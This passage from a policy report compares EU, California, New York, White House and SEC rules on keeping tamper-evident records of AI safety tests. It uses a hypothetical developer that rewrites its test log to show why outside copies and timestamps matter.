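| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, reasons for changes, a report on each model, serious incidents | The company, though anyone can save the web page | The public; a state office for incidents | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
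| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | The same | The public; an office in the state's financial regulator | That office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Nothing specific | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor the company hires; a committee of its board | No penalty in the accord |
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f), for brokers | Business records, in unalterable form or with every change | The broker's system | An outside party, if the broker appoints one | The SEC and the industry's own regulator | Fines, and prison in serious cases |

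The EU fines are the higher of the two amounts, except for smaller companies. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, about a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The logging duties are in the rules for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

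The hazard test in the example falls outside these articles because build 7 is a model that the developer is testing before release. Even if the articles applied, they would not help much. They do not mention hash chains, outside clocks or outside copies, so the log that the employee rewrote on 29 April could satisfy them. A developer that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could also delete the 1 March entry at the start of September.

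The duties are more useful when the provider and the deployer each keep their own log. If a bank and the supplier of its credit-scoring system both record each decision, a regulator can compare the two logs and find decisions that one party removed. This works only if the bank makes its own record instead of getting a copy from the supplier.

Companies do not have to meet any of these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

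| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logging by stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Logging by high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| The AI Office's new powers of investigation | In force |
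| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Because of the delay, a private employer's hiring tool launched in November 2027 might never have to keep these logs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

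The same regulation gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, much stronger powers over records. These powers cover most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. The Office can order a company to retain any data and documents it needs to assess compliance. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, seal them during the inspection, and question staff and record the answers. It can also appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it refuses, or up to about €1.4 million a day for the developer with €10 billion in annual income. A company can also be fined for giving a misleading answer to a voluntary request.

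The investigators at OpenAI had no powers comparable to those of the AI Office. But the Office can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers keep many of their staff and machines elsewhere. A retention order also can't restore a log that the company has already rewritten, because it preserves only the version that exists when the order arrives. If the Office takes a copy of that version, it can detect any later change by comparing the two.

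### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The developer's 20% limit falls under the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which require companies to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A company can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed at least its chapter on safety and security, although Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law in some other way.

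A signatory writes a safety framework that defines measurable levels of risk and says which levels it will accept. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The signatory gives the AI Office access to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of adopting it. It also gives the Office a report on each new model by the time of release, and keeps its evaluation documentation for at least ten years after the release.

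Suppose the developer adopted the 20% limit as part of its framework on 1 March and the AI Office saved a copy within about a week. The Office's record would show that the limit existed no later than about a month before the test, and the Office has no reason to help the developer. This is the best evidence of prior commitment that any of the five AI instruments could produce. It depends on the Office saving the file, because the Code provides only for access, which a company could give through a link to its own server. The Code does not require a qualified timestamp under eIDAS.

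The Code also allows a company to describe its risk levels in general terms in its framework and wait until the model report to state the number of attempts, the grading rules and the pass mark. The report is due at release, when the company already has the score.

The Code's eighth commitment covers assurance, meaning checks on whether the company's risk management works. It places no direct duties on outside assurance providers, as Gomez and colleagues explain. The company decides who is responsible for these checks, documents the choice and reports the results to its board or an equivalent body, so everyone involved can work inside the operator's trust domain. The Code separately calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators test what the model can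 do, and their job does not include finding out when the company chose its limit.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a court could end up deciding a dispute like the one over OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.3-Codex. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

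A 30-day deadline for publishing changes is long enough for a developer to hide a change until after a release. Suppose the developer's published framework sets the limit at 15%, the model scores 17% on 10 April, and the developer raises the limit to 20% the next day. It can release the model on 1 May and publish the change on 11 May. If the framework never gave a number, the developer could argue that moving from 15% to 20% was not a material change. By contrast, the deadline for reporting option grants is two business days.

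The law's ban on false statements is more useful. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it followed its framework. A developer that announced it had fixed the limit on 1 March, when it had chosen the limit on 11 April, would very probably break this rule. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

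To prove the statement false, the attorney general would need records, and most of them would be on the developer's servers. SB 53's one retention rule covers redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep its own copy of the unredacted information for five years. The developer's staff may be a better source, since the law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a violation. An engineer who had run the three unlogged tests could tell the attorney general about them.

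Some records reach the state soon after they are written. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law doesn't require it, but a developer could add the latest root hash of its log to each summary, which would commit it to every earlier entry with little extra work.

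The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had stricter rules on records. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and to keep this information for as long as the model was in use plus five years. They also had to keep the dates of every revision to their safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced much of its text with wording close to California's. The final act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeat violations.

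Neither state requires an outside audit. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and to state in their report on a new model to what extent outside evaluators took part. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company puts controls on its models during training and deployment, for example to stop them breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator.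 A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers requires anyone to keep records, date them or give outsiders a copy. An auditor can't work without records, so some duty to keep them may be implied, but each company decides what to keep and for how long. The accord also does not call for companies to state their safety limits before a test.

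The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies will announce a timetable for their technical controls by the end of December, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

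The order of the dates affects what evidence an auditor can get. An auditor who starts on 31 December can ask the company to log the controls properly from the first day, and could hold a copy of the standards before anyone measures a model against them. METR's staff arrived at Anthropic too late to do this for the company's earlier tests. But an auditor can also meet the accord's terms by signing a contract in December and reading whatever the company offers in the autumn.

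Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not say who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The criticism is still sound, because two companies could both meet the December deadline with audits that provide very different levels of assurance.

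The accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law. Until then, its legal force comes mostly from general laws against deceiving consumers or investors. A company could face a case under those laws if it knowingly and falsely claimed in public to have met the accord.

### Scoring the pledges of 2023

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

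The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. A company might protect its weights very well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. A company could also earn a point by publishing a description of a practice it had abandoned, since the researchers had no access to its systems. They excluded leaks and press reports, so each score depended on what the company chose to say about itself.

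Wang and colleagues note that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep. They also note that outsiders could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway. To tell, outsiders would have needed a dated description of each company's practices from before it signed.

They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on each commitment, for example six months later. The 2026 accord allows more outside scrutiny than its predecessor because an auditor may see what a company cannot publish. But it does not yet require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so an outsider who repeated the exercise in 2027 might be able to confirm little more than that a company had announced an auditor.

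### What brokers have to keep

US stockbrokers have worked under much stricter rules for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep certain business records, mostly for three or six years, and paragraph (f) governs electronic storage. From 1997, brokers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2016, the industry's own regulator, FINRA, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in alterable form.

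The SEC added an alternative to unalterable storage in October 2022 because such storage worked poorly with brokers' everyday systems, and many firms kept a second copy of their records only to satisfy the rule. A broker may now use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to recreate the original record and every interim version.

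Under this rule, the employee who changed the limit from 15% to 20% would leave an entry with a name and the date 29 April, and the old limit would still be recoverable. This protects against an employee who cannot control the audit-trail software, but a company that does control it could build a new log with a matching trail, just as it can rebuild a hash chain. Similarly, a company that uses unalterable storage can write a false record to a new disk and discard the old one.

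Brokers have less opportunity to do this because a trade leaves records with the exchange, the clearing house and the customer, which SEC examiners can compare. A hazard test may leave records only with the developer. Brokers also face a harsher deterrent. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the same statute would cover an AI developer that altered its test log to mislead a federal agency.

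Before the 2022 change, brokers also had to appoint an outside party that could download their electronic records and would promise to give them to regulators if the broker did not. They can now name one of their own senior executives instead. Firms had argued that giving an outsider access to everything was a security risk. Naming an executive makes it harder for a company to blame a missing record on its software, but the executive works inside the trust domain and may want the same model release as everyone else there.

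Even strict storage rules do not preserve records that never enter the store. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it had not preserved business messages that its staff, including managers, had sent by WhatsApp, text and personal email. Like the developer's three unlogged tests, those messages never entered the store.

An AI rule could copy Rule 17a-4(f)'s choice between unalterable storage and a full audit trail almost unchanged, and apply it to test plans, run logs, grading changes and release decisions. It would do better to bring back the outside party than to copy the 2022 option, and that party could hold encrypted entries to meet the security objection. The AI rule would also need to make developers register each official test with a regulator before it starts and send the regulator the log's latest root every day, neither of which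 Rule 17a-4(f) requires. A year of roots from one developer would be less than 12 kilobytes.
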